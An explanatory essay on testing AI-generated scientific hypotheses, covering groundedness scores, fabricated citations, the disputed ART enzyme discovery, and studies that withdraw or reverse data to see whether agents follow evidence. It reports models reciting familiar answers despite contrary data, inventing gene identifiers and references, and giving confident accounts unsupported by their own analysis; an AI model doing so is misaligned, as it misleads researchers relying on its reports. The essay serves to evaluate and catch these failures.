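Groundedness can rise while accuracy falls. When Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini relevant papers to read, the groundedness of its hypotheses rose for all three types of question, including from 74% to 83% for chemicals and genes. But accuracy fell for all three types, from an average of 58.79% to 56.67%. This is probably because the model borrowed statements from the papers, which the checker could then easily find, without drawing better conclusions. So a higher groundedness score is a reason to prefer one hypothesis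 over another from the same system, but it is poor evidence that one system is more accurate than another.

The errors that survived the filter fit this explanation. Xiong and colleagues describe two typical kinds of wrong hypothesis with high groundedness. In one, the model concluded that two things were unrelated despite evidence that they were related. In the other, it did no real reasoning and only repeated or paraphrased the material it had received, which can score 1.0 for groundedness even though a paraphrase of a published paper adds nothing new.

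Most real hypotheses don't come with an answer key, as those in TruthHypo do. To see whether groundedness was useful for open-ended questions, Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write five free-form hypotheses for each of a set of research backgrounds. They paired the best-grounded hypothesis for each background with the worst-grounded one and kept 54 pairs with a large gap in groundedness. The better-grounded hypotheses averaged 84% groundedness and the others 41%. Two experts judged which hypothesis in each pair was more likely to be true and chose the better-grounded one 59% of the time. GPT-4o chose it 61% of the time on the same task.

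This preference is small for such a large gap in groundedness, and it may be due to chance. Xiong and colleagues report a p-value of 0.027 for the experts, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real preference. It matches a one-sided test on 108 independent judgements, but there were only 54 pairs, and the experts agreed on 80% of them. A two-sided test on 54 pairs gives a p-value of roughly 0.2. Nobody tested the hypotheses either, so the experts were only giving opinions about which were true. The TruthHypo results are better evidence for KnowHD.

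### True claims without sources and false claims with them

A literature check can count against a true claim that is too new to have any support. In TruthHypo, for example, the background database did not link any of the pairs in the questions, so a checker that accepted only recorded relations would have rejected every real relation in the test. Groundedness still helped because KnowHD scores the reasoning as well as the conclusion, and the claims leading to a new conclusion can have sources even if the conclusion does not.

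A literature check of Don Swanson's fish-oil proposal in 1986 would have found sources for each of its two links but none that joined them. If the new claim is the only part of a mechanism without support, an experiment should test that claim. If several steps have no support, the proposal is closer to a guess, and a laboratory with limited time would do better to test something else first.

The opposite failure is to accept a false claim because a bad source supports it. KnowHD ranks passages by their words and ignores study quality, so a weak paper can support a claim as strongly as a large trial. A source may also describe something that does not exist, such as the invented disease bixonimania, or the source itself may not exist.

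In a 2026 letter to The Lancet, *Fabricated citations*, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues measured how often published biomedical papers cite nonexistent articles. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they built an automated system and ran it on 2,471,758 open-access papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Of the roughly 125.6 million references in these papers, the system checked the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives each article it indexes, and left out the other 23%.

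The audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to ThePrint. That is about one in 24,000 of the references checked, so the great majority of citations in published papers refer to real articles. But Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose about tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

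The timing fits the spread of language models, which are known to invent references, but the audit could not determine the cause. According to Practical Neurology, Topaz and colleagues considered careless use of AI, deliberate misconduct, and paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) as explanations. The journal also notes that they estimated how many of the flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabricated references the system missed. The true number is probably higher, particularly because invented articles have no genuine PubMed identifier, so many references to them may have been among those the audit left out.

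These rates do not apply to text straight from a language model, such as a newly generated mechanism, because nobody has checked it yet. The papers in the audit had authors, and usually reviewers and editors, who could have removed false references before publication.

A reader who tries to open each cited source will discover any that do not exist. Checking only that a source exists, as the audit did, does not show whether it supports the sentence that cites it. Practical Neurology reports that the letter recommends automated reference checks when authors submit a paper, and a search for fabricated references in papers already published. That search would be a large job. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected, so later authors and AI systems can still copy the false references.

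### Searching for earlier statements of the idea

The last stage is to find out whether the mechanism is new. This matters for credit and for judging whether the mechanism is true. If someone proposed it earlier, other researchers may have tested it, and their results are better evidence than any new argument. The search should also cover results that would rule the mechanism out. For example, a physics argument developed with GPT-5 was published without taking into account a relevant result from 1990.

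The search should begin with a description that avoids any newly coined name, since earlier researchers will have used a different one. Searching for pairs of components as well as the complete mechanism is also useful. In biology, a researcher can also compare the DNA or protein sequence with databases, which works regardless of what the sequence has been named. The reference list of the closest earlier paper leads to older work, and the papers that cite that paper lead to newer work.

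Preprints, doctoral theses, patents and conference abstracts may describe the same idea even when no journal article does. Specialists may also know of unpublished work, so asking two or three of them can help. A language model's opinion is a poor substitute for theirs, because models may favour AI-generated ideas when judging novelty, as some did in Bao and colleagues' study.

After the search, the researcher should briefly state the closest earlier work, exactly how the proposed mechanism differs from it, and where and when they looked. Others can check a claim such as "We found no published description in these databases by this date", but no search can establish that nobody has seen the mechanism before.

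### A new pattern around a known enzyme

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) shows why this difference matters. In it, the company reported that its AI model Claude had autonomously discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a gene-editing tool. Its DNA contains an array of repeats, and short RNA copies made from that array guide an enzyme to its target.

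About 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), they gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them for human scientists. One agent noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an enzyme. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper report, adds that the agent compared the system with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before passing the system on for human review.

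Anthropic called the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and an array of repeating units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Anthropic acknowledged that earlier studies had identified the enzyme. It claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner gene.

Human scientists then studied the system in the laboratory. In the technical report *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues found that the array is highly active when one of these viruses infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria. The array produces a set of separate short RNAs. This is good evidence that the repeats do something during infection, but it does not show what.

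No experiment had shown that the system edits genes, and its function in the virus remained unknown. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the technical report as saying that its authors "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active".

The comparison with CRISPR may lead readers to fill this gap themselves. Anthropic wrote that only a handful of other systems combine these features, and that all of them are programmable and perform operations such as cutting, copying or pasting DNA. The resemblance is a sensible reason to study ART further, but it doesn't show that ART works in the same way.

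A mechanism in which the short RNAs guide the enzyme to particular targets would need at least five claims. There is evidence for three: the enzyme's gene is present, an array lies beside it, and the array produces short RNAs. There is no evidence yet that the enzyme is active or that the RNAs guide it. The groundedness score would again be 0.6, with the essential causal step unsupported. Yoon and colleagues wrote only that their results suggest a system directed by distinct RNAs.

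Some biologists thought the announcement made too much of the find. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026) describes a widely shared post by a biologist who argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. But Anthropic's announcement quotes Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, as calling the work "genuinely intriguing" and worth further investigation. These views are compatible, since a pattern can deserve study before anyone knows what it does.

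### Mestre's claim of earlier work

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had already noticed the pattern, according to Bot Mutiny. He said he first came across the enzymes in 2022, in jumbo phages, which are viruses of bacteria with unusually large genomes. His team had studied the enzymes for four years and nicknamed them "jumbotrons", but had not published their findings. They had known about the repeats for more than a year.

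Mestre's team had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using Anthropic's models to write code and draft manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic might have trained later models on this information. If so, Claude might have been repeating the team's observation instead of making its own.

Anthropic replied that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It also said that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its molecular biology team had no access to them.

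Anthropic's first point and Mestre's claim to have known about the repeats can both be true, because Anthropic's statement concerns published work and Mestre's team had published nothing on the system. Even a perfect literature search in September 2026 would not have found their observation. Asking specialists might have revealed it, since Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the New York Times that "many of us know about these systems". It is unclear whether he meant only the enzymes, which were already in the literature, or the repeats as well.

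Whether Claude learned of the pattern from Mestre's files is a separate question. Yoon and colleagues report that, in the session transcripts, Claude recognised the repeats by reading the DNA directly. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This supports Anthropic's account, because a model that can spot the repeats in raw sequence does not need to have read about them. Something in training could still have made the model more likely to look there or to treat the pattern as interesting. Only Anthropic's training records could settle that directly, and the company's denial is the best public evidence of what they contain.

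Mestre restated his position to CNN in October, Recul reports, saying of Anthropic's result, "It is essentially the same finding." He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and said he could not show that it had. He thought it more plausible that the search had relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment.

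The available accounts partly support him on human direction. According to Anthropic's announcement, its scientists contributed only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. But Bot Mutiny notes that the technical report describes two phases. The agents searched without human intervention in the first, but in the second the human authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Claude may therefore have found the pattern by itself, but people guided much of the later work to characterise it.

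The work appeared on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, on 11 October. When Recul described the dispute five days later, the preprint had not been peer reviewed, and outsiders still could not compare it with Mestre's unpublished drafts. Dated drafts and sequence files from Mestre's team could show when the team noticed the repeats and whether it had connected them with the same enzyme and partner gene. Finding out what ART does would take further experiments, whichever group saw it first.

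## Testing whether the explanation depends on the evidence

A mechanism can pass a literature check without depending on the data it is meant to explain. Suppose a research agent receives a new dataset and reports that a certain protein drives a disease. Published papers may support every claim in the report because the model learned those papers in training and would have written much the same about any dataset on that disease. The report may be right, but when the next dataset shows something the papers did not predict, an agent that works this way will explain the result they did predict, even though it did not occur.

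A researcher can test whether an AI's explanation depends on the evidence by changing the data and seeing whether the explanation changes too. The test needs three versions of a dataset. If the explanation depends on the evidence, the AI should keep it when the evidence is intact, replace it with a warning when the evidence is removed, and reverse it when the evidence is reversed.

### Building the three versions

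In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran this test on agents that analyse single-cell data, which record gene activity in individual cells. They took multiple-choice questions from BAISBench, a benchmark based on published single-cell studies. One question is which gene identified endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels, in human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1, a textbook marker of these cells.

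For each question, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic in advance, a calculation that gives the answer from the data alone. For the tendon question, they took each gene's average activity in endothelial cells and subtracted its average activity in all other cells. On the original data, PECAM1 has the largest difference. They then edited the files:

- **Intact:** they shuffled the order of the cells and genes and renamed the cells and donors.
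- **Withdrawn:** they deleted PECAM1 from every part of the file.
- **Reversed:** they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7 in every cell, so that PAX7 now marked the endothelial cells.

The edits depended on the question. Where the answer was the most common cell type, for example, they withdrew the evidence by making the candidate types equally common and reversed it by removing cells of the leading type. They recalculated the statistic on every edited file and kept only the versions that gave the planned result. They therefore knew the correct response to each version, which they would not have known if they had simply added noise to the data.

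Edits can leave traces in the files. During development, one agent could tell that two files had been swapped because a compressed file's header still contained its old name. Some files also contained summaries of the original data. Zhang and Li removed this information by running every file, including the unedited ones, through the same program.

A single statistic could settle the answer to only 22 of the benchmark's 193 questions. Zhang and Li dropped four of these because the original data did not support the official answer. In one case, the gene in question did not appear in the files, so an agent could have earned full marks only by getting the answer from somewhere else.

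### Why one run cannot show where an answer came from

Zhang and Li prove that reading an agent's code and reasoning from a single run is not enough to show that its answer depends on the data. For any run in which an agent analyses a dataset and gives an answer, there could be a second agent that carries out the same steps and gives the same answer on that dataset, but would give that answer on any other dataset too. The two records are identical, so no reader or model judge who sees only that run can tell the agents apart. Similarly, a thermometer stuck at 20°C is correct in a room at 20°C, and the fault appears only when the room's temperature changes.

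Repeating the run on the same data does not show whether the answer depends on the data, because an answer that ignores the data can also be the same every time. *When Stability Fails* (2026) describes a test in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each received a table of gene activity and had to rank genes from it. In each run, Claude returned 20 gene identifiers that looked real but were not in the table, and repeated runs produced the same ones.

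Zhang and Li therefore score each answer on all three conditions that an evidence-based answer should meet. Evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA) is the share of runs that give the correct answer on the original data, react when the evidence is withdrawn and follow it when it is reversed:

**EGA = Pr[ a(E) = k and ( a(W) ≠ a(E) or flag(W) ) and a(R) = k′ ]**

Here E, W and R are the original, withdrawn and reversed data, and a(E) is the agent's answer on the original data. The correct answer is k, and k′ is the option that the reversed data support. The term flag(W) means the agent said the withdrawn data could not settle the question. A stricter version of the measure gives credit only for saying this, not for switching to another answer. The formula does not include the intact version, which Zhang and Li use separately to check that answers stay the same when only the file's appearance changes.

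### What the agents did with PECAM1

Zhang and Li tested six agents. Three were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, running in the coding tool Claude Code. Two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and GPT-5.6-Terra in a similar tool, Codex CLI. The sixth was Biomni, a biomedical research agent, running on Sonnet 5. None had web access. Biomni answered each version of a question once, and the other five agents answered it three times, which gives 16 runs on the tendon question.

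| Agent | Runs | Original data | PECAM1 deleted | PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 3 | PECAM1 | PECAM1, with a statement that the data cannot decide | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 2 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PAX7 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6-Sol | 9 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |
| Biomni | 1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 | PECAM1 |

All 16 runs were correct on the original data, so ordinary accuracy is 100%. Only the three Haiku runs met all the conditions, so evidence-grounded accuracy is 19% (3 of 16).

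Opus 5.5 reported that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and chose it anyway as "the only option left". The other three genes are well-known markers of other cell types, so an agent can choose PECAM1 by elimination without any data on it. The two Terra runs in which the answer changed after the swap but not after the deletion fit this pattern. The eleven runs in which the answer was always PECAM1 look more like recall, although the answers alone cannot prove what happened inside the model.

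### Results on all 18 questions

On average, the three Claude agents in Claude Code answered 95% of the questions correctly when given the data and 83% when given only the question and some background. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%, and the other agents did no better.

| Agent | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed reversed evidence | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
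| Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |
| Biomni (Sonnet 5) | 100% | not tested | 67% | 39% |

Chance variation does not explain these results. The Claude agents gave the same answer as before 98% of the time on the intact versions, and two runs on the original data agreed equally often.

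When the evidence was missing, the Claude agents said so in 35% of runs, but in 84% of those they still gave the original answer. This was partly because the multiple-choice format gave them no way to decline. Zhang and Li added the option "The provided data are insufficient to determine the answer" and ran the Claude agents again. The agents never chose it when they had the original data, but they chose it in 57% of runs when the evidence was missing. With the evidence missing, the credit they earned for the original answer fell from 77% to 31%.

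The extra option helped much less with reversed evidence, because those data do support an answer. Without the option, the Claude agents gave the answer supported by the reversed evidence in 61% of runs and kept the original answer in 30%.

Haiku 4.5 was the least accurate agent but had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Sonnet 5 had the lowest, although it made no mistakes on the original data. This doesn't show that weaker models use evidence better, because part of Haiku's lead came from switching answers without saying that anything was missing when data was withdrawn. On the stricter measure, all the agents scored between 17% and 28%. With only six agents, the tendency for more accurate agents to score lower could also be due to chance.

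### When it is reasonable to distrust the data

Evidence-grounded accuracy is too harsh on an agent that openly reports a conflict between the data and earlier work and explains why it trusts the earlier work more. One of Zhang and Li's reversals moved the activity of RHO, the gene for the light-sensitive protein in the eye's rod cells, from rods to cones. Sonnet 5 found RHO highest in cones, concluded that the column "looks mis-annotated" and answered rods. The measure counts this run as a failure, although Sonnet 5 was in a sense right, because the values had been altered. A biologist who found PAX7 in blood vessel cells would probably also suspect a labelling error before doubting established biology.

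Few of the failures were like this. Most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. The agents also changed their answers to match only 67% of the reversals that would look ordinary to a biologist, such as a change in which cell type is more common. When an agent doesn't report a conflict, someone relying on it to interpret new data could miss a discovery.

Zhang and Li had each agent rate how well the data supported its answer, and these ratings were more informative than the written answers. On reversed data, agents claimed full support in 84% of the runs where they followed the evidence, compared with 13% of the runs where they kept the old answer.

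Model judges made the problem worse when they could see the official answer. A judge based on Opus 5.5 compared one run that followed the reversed evidence with one that did not, and it gave the higher score to the run that followed the evidence only about 12% of the time. This rose to about 82% when Zhang and Li told the judge that matching the official answer was not enough and that the agent's own analysis had to support its conclusion.

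### Hiding the gene names

An agent might ignore reversed evidence because it cannot analyse the data well, or because its prior knowledge overrides the analysis. To separate these explanations, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code, such as G21386, in ten of the questions and in the matching data. The numbers stayed the same, but the agents could no longer use prior knowledge of what each gene does.

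With names hidden, the Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. With data, it fell only from 94% to 91%. The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%, and evidence-grounded accuracy rose from 39% to 69%. The GPT agents improved similarly. The agents could already do the analysis, so prior knowledge is the most likely reason for their earlier failures. But hiding names also removes other clues, so prior knowledge may not be the only reason.

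The agents still guessed by elimination when the names were coded. When the correct gene was missing, they checked the other three, found that none fitted, and chose the code they could not find. The original answer still earned 52% of the available credit on the withdrawn data, down from 79%.

Zhang and Li also used four synthetic genetics problems from a benchmark called GeneBench-Pro, where recall offers little help. One of them shows that an answer can depend entirely on the evidence and still be wrong. It asks for the difference between two groups in how strongly two stretches of DNA make contact. Opus 5.5 estimated the difference as 1.87. When Zhang and Li swapped the groups, its estimate became −1.87, as it should. But the true values were 2.40 and −2.40, and both estimates were too far off to count as correct.

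The study's main weakness is its size. With 18 questions, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversed evidence runs from 39% to 80%. The questions also concern published findings, many of them familiar, so recall probably helped the model more than it would with a new mechanism. A model cannot recall the correct answer for a new mechanism, but it can still recall the most familiar explanation for similar findings, and a reader could not tell from the answer that it had done so.

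Testing a mechanism directly would mean changing the mechanism that generates the data. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) describes such a design, using pairs of artificial worlds. In each pair, one world follows a famous law and the other follows an altered version, and the agent can make the same kinds of observation in both. The paper does not yet quantify how much prior knowledge interferes, because the control runs in the worlds with famous laws are incomplete.

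### Explaining lists of random genes

Another way to withdraw the evidence is to replace it with random input. Many experiments produce a list of genes whose activity changed together, and researchers want to know what biological process the genes share. If someone picks the genes at random instead, there is usually nothing to explain, and a system that still offers an explanation is not relying on the list.

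*Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function* (Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues, 2025; first published online in November 2024) used an early version of this control. The researchers took gene sets from the Gene Ontology, a database that groups genes by function, and made a half-random copy and a fully random copy of each. They asked five language models to name each set's main process, explain it and give a confidence score from 0 to 1, and to answer "system of unrelated proteins" when their confidence was zero.

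GPT-4 gave zero confidence for 87% of the random gene sets and at least medium confidence for 96% of the real ones. The other four models, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro, Mixtral Instruct and Llama2 70b, named functions for random sets with unwarranted confidence. But GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Mixtral Instruct were about as good as GPT-4 at naming the real sets, so a test using only real sets would not have shown this difference. Enrichment analysis, a standard statistical method that checks whether a list of genes overlaps a known gene set more than chance would predict, correctly found no such overlap for 73% of the random sets.

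All of these models are now old, and a later test with a newer one was much less reassuring. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, gradually replaced the genes in 4,146 Gene Ontology sets with random ones. They used GPT-4o and changed the instructions to ask for up to five functions per list. Average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the real sets to 0.69 for completely random ones.

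GPT-4o also hardly ever declined. At every level of contamination, it produced at least 20,548 of a possible 20,730 functions, or five for each set. This does not show that GPT-4o is worse than GPT-4, because the instructions had changed too. A request for "up to five functions" may lead a model to give all five. The 87% figure therefore applies to GPT-4 with one set of instructions, and a laboratory that changes the wording needs to repeat the control.

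Tan and colleagues propose a statistical check that does not rely on the model's confidence. Software converts descriptions of the genes and of the proposed function into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The check then measures whether the listed genes are closer in meaning to the function than other genes are. It supported 83.2% of the functions that GPT-4o proposed for real gene sets, 43.2% when half the genes were random and 6.4% when all were random. Because closeness in meaning does not show whether a gene activates or suppresses a process, the check can help reject a mechanism but cannot confirm one.

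Newer models may be better at declining to answer when a question has no valid answer. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) includes questions about gene synonyms and chromosome locations where the correct choice is "no right answer". Within each model family, larger and newer models tended to choose it more often, though results differed between the two kinds of question. But it is probably easier to recognise that a factual question has no answer than that a list of real genes has no common theme.

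### Real pathways that the genes do not support

Most gene lists fall somewhere between perfect and random, and a model's explanation may fit only part of the list. In *PathGround*, Ye (2026) gave GPT-4.1 229 lists built from known pathways (sets of genes that work together in one process) and asked it to name three to five pathways for each list. Ye then checked whether each named pathway existed in either of two standard databases and whether enough of the listed genes belonged to it. The pathway had to contain at least three genes from the list, and the overlap had to be either larger than chance would produce or at least 8% of the list.

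GPT-4.1 rarely invented pathways. Of those it named, 96.7% matched a database entry, but the genes supported only 70.8%. In one case, the gene list contained 15 genes from the cycle that cells use to extract energy from food, plus three immune genes. GPT-4.1 added "Interferon Signaling", an immune pathway with only two of the listed genes. A literature check would confirm that this pathway exists and that both genes belong to it.

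These errors were not apparent from the wording of the explanations. Ye classed 93.8% of the explanations for unsupported pathways as cautious, compared with 91.2% for supported ones.

Ye also ran the equivalent of the intact version by shuffling the order of the genes in 60 of the lists. The order carries no information, yet GPT-4.1 returned the same set of pathways only 27% of the time. The old and new sets had an average overlap of 0.68, measured as the number of pathways they shared divided by the number of distinct pathways across both. Replacing one pathway in a set of five gives an overlap of 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Deleting a fifth of the genes had about the same effect as shuffling them.

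Ye could not fully rule out random variation in OpenAI's service, and the 60 lists included more of the difficult cases. Even so, the secondary pathways in such an answer deserve little trust until they reappear under several orderings. Zhang and Li's agents were far more stable, but they chose from a few options, while GPT-4.1 had to generate names itself.

*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) tested whether language models could tell which treatments change the activity of a particular gene. A model can do fairly well across many genes by learning which ones respond to almost any treatment. When the test compared treatments for a single gene, the models' predictions were close to chance, although their explanations often named plausible biological links. The paper recommends showing the model related treatments that did and did not change the gene's activity, so that it has to explain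 the difference.

### Seeing a cause where there is none

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, found that models also infer causes when they have no prior knowledge to recall, such as facts about particular genes. They adapted a psychology experiment on the illusion of causality, the belief that one thing causes another when no evidence supports it. Each model read a list of 20 to 100 patients showing who took a medicine and who recovered, then rated the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

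In all 1,000 lists, patients recovered equally often with and without the medicine. In one example, 40 of 100 treated patients recovered, and so did 40 of 100 untreated patients. The standard measure of the relation is the difference between the two recovery rates:

**P(recovery with medicine) − P(recovery without it) = 0.40 − 0.40 = 0**

The correct rating is therefore 0, but GPT-4o-Mini averaged 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33.1. GPT-4o-Mini never gave the correct rating, Claude gave it 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%.

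Prior knowledge could justify a model's positive rating for a real drug such as paracetamol. But ratings were no lower for invented pairs such as "Glimber medicine" and "Drizzlemorn disorder", and if anything were slightly higher. Hiding names worked well for Zhang and Li but would not correct this error, which resembles the tendency to avoid proposing null hypotheses that Bao and colleagues found.

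The ratings probably exaggerate the problem somewhat. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid the ends of a scale, and they did not compare the models with a matching group of people. They also did not prompt the models to work through the numbers step by step. With only 20 patients, equal recovery rates do not rule out a real effect, although this hardly justifies a rating of 76. All three models are now out of date, and a current agent that can run code could quickly calculate the difference. The experiment is still easy to run on a new system.

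### Whether agents use evidence as they work

The tests so far compare answers. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues examined how agents handled evidence while working towards an answer (*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, 2026). They ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas. In one task, the agent identifies the ions in an unknown solution by adding reagents and watching for colours and solids. In another, it works out a hidden electrical circuit from resistance measurements. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Newer models have since replaced all three.

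The study's best-known figures come from a sample of 626 traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent wrote and did. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the tested models, labelled the steps in each trace as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments and so on, then marked the links between them, such as a test that produced evidence. Ríos-García and colleagues searched the resulting diagrams for patterns. In 68% of traces, the agent collected evidence and then ignored it. In 26%, it revised a hypothesis because evidence had refuted it.

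| Share of traces in which the agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored some evidence | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Revised a hypothesis after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |

A trace counts toward the 68% if the agent left even one result unused, so the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignored. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which performed best on the tasks, appears to have ignored evidence most often, possibly because it used tools the most and so had more results to leave unused. The 26% is also hard to interpret alone, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise.

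The labelling could also have inflated the first figure. The model had instructions to leave out any link it was uncertain about, and evidence without a link counts as ignored. It also read each trace in short, overlapping sections, so it could have missed a result that the agent used much later. Three experts checked the labels in 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them, but experts who mainly review existing labels may overlook missing ones.

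The traces still agree with Zhang and Li's results. In both studies, agents obtained relevant evidence but did not take it into account in their conclusions. Traces can help a researcher find the step where this happened, particularly if the system has to record each change of belief, but the researcher can only find out whether the conclusion depended on the evidence by changing the data.

Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that better software around the model would help much. In their statistical analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained differences in success, and the design of the software accounted for 1.5%. But they compared only two common designs. Zhang and Li obtained large improvements by hiding gene names and by letting the agent say that the data were insufficient, and neither change requires a new model.

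### A test for a laboratory's own system

A laboratory can run a small version of these tests on the system it already uses. In Zhang and Li's study, a typical run took less than a minute, so most of the work is preparing the files.

1. **Choose about 20 questions** that a simple calculation on the laboratory's own data can answer. Write down the calculation before editing anything. Include unpublished results, which the model is less likely to have learned.
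2. **Make an intact, a withdrawn and a reversed version of each dataset.** Repeat the calculation on every file to confirm that the edit worked. Save all the files, including the original, with the same program, so that names and summaries do not reveal the edits.
3. **Add some input with nothing to explain,** such as random gene lists or a treatment with equal outcomes in both groups.
4. **List the claims that should change.** For an explanation like Kosmos's account of ageing neurons, swapping the labels for young and old animals should make the claimed loss of flippase activity become a gain. If the report still describes a loss, it did not come from the data.
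5. **Run every version at least three times,** each in a new session with the same instructions. Switch off web search and memory. Allow the answer "the data are insufficient", and ask how well the data support the conclusion. Run each question once more without any data.
6. **Calculate evidence-grounded accuracy** and report it beside accuracy with and without data. Compare the changes on the intact versions with the ordinary variation between repeated runs.
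7. **Read the runs that kept the old answer.** Separate those that reported a conflict from those that did not. If the system often ignores reversed evidence, replace the names with codes and try again. If that helps, have the system finish its analysis with coded names before it sees the real ones.

*The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) lists challenges that suggest further tests for systems that work through long conversations. A tester can give the system two contradictory sources, suggest that a mere correlation is causal, or press the system towards a conclusion that the evidence does not support.

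A test of 20 questions can reveal a serious problem, but it is too small to rank systems with similar accuracy. If a system meets all the conditions on 8 of 20 questions, its evidence-grounded accuracy is 40%, with a 95% interval from about 22% to 61%.

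## Comparing rival mechanisms that fit the same data

An explanation that passes all these tests can still be false. Suppose a research agent finds more of a protein in people with a disease and concludes that the protein causes the disease. The agent withdraws the claim when the evidence is missing and reverses it when the evidence is reversed. But the original data would fit just as well if the disease raised the level of the protein.

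Underidentification means that the available data fit several conflicting mechanisms equally well. A researcher has to work out what each mechanism predicts and look for where the predictions differ. Deleting or reversing the data does not reveal underidentification, because the rival explanations all change together.

### Two mechanisms with the same numbers

Suppose researchers record whether each of many people has a protein in the blood (X), inflammation (M) and a disease (Y). Each is either present (1) or absent (0). Two mechanisms could connect them:

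- **Mechanism A:** the protein causes inflammation, and inflammation causes the disease (X → M → Y).
- **Mechanism B:** inflammation causes both the protein and the disease (X ← M → Y).

M is 1 in half the people, and X and Y each match M with probability 0.8. So 80% of people with inflammation have the disease, compared with 20% of those without it.

How likely is the disease in someone who has the protein? Under mechanism A, the protein brings on inflammation with probability 0.8. The disease can then occur with inflammation (0.8 × 0.8) or without it (0.2 × 0.2):

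**0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68**

Under mechanism B, the protein does not cause inflammation but is still a sign of it. People with both the protein and inflammation make up 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 of the population, and people with the protein but no inflammation make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. The chance that someone with the protein has inflammation is therefore 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8. The rest of the calculation is the same as for mechanism A, and the answer is again 0.68.

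All three things are present in 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 32% of people under both mechanisms. Each of the other seven combinations also has the same frequency under both, so no analysis of these records could favour A over B.

The mechanisms differ once someone forces X to 1, for example by giving everybody the protein. Under mechanism A, inflammation follows with probability 0.8, so the chance of disease is still 0.68. Under mechanism B, the extra protein has no effect on inflammation, which remains present in half of the people:

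**0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.50**

This is the rate of disease in the whole population, so the protein has done nothing.

A third rival, mechanism C, is the reverse chain, in which the disease would cause inflammation, which would raise the protein. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that the reverse chain implies the same statistical pattern as A and B.

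| | A: X → M → Y | B: X ← M → Y | C: Y → M → X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Y in people observed to have X | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
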